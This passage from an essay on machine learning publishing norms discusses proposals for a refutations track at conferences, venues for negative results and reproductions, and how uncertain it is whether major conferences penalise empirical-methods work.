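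*HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposed publishing papers whatever their results, as registered reports do, but conceded that there are too few good reviewers to do this for all research. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make a narrower proposal in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Conferences accept some misleading or wrong papers, as any system of peer review will, but have no robust process for correcting them. A separate track would give critics a publication that counts for their careers. The paper includes a sample submission that challenges a paper selected for a talk at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. Such a track would reward people who test others' claims, but it would do less for researchers who want to test their own before publishing, since they would still face the ordinary reviewers.

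Herrmann and colleagues welcome the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS launched in 2021, the workshop series "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" on unexpected negative results, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accepts attempts to reproduce published results. But they don't think these are enough. The journal describes itself as a place for topics that mainstream venues may not yet accept, which suggests that those venues haven't changed. They want the main conferences to take such work too, so that it doesn't end up in less prestigious side events.

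It is unclear whether the main conferences have changed, because the survey of reinforcement learning papers and Oh's count of "state of the art" claims each cover only one year. The size of the penalty is also uncertain. Herrmann and colleagues say from experience that papers on how to do empirical research can be hard to publish at major venues yet become highly cited. One of their reviewers suggested that conferences record their reasons for rejecting papers, which would show whether experimental studies without a top score fare worse.
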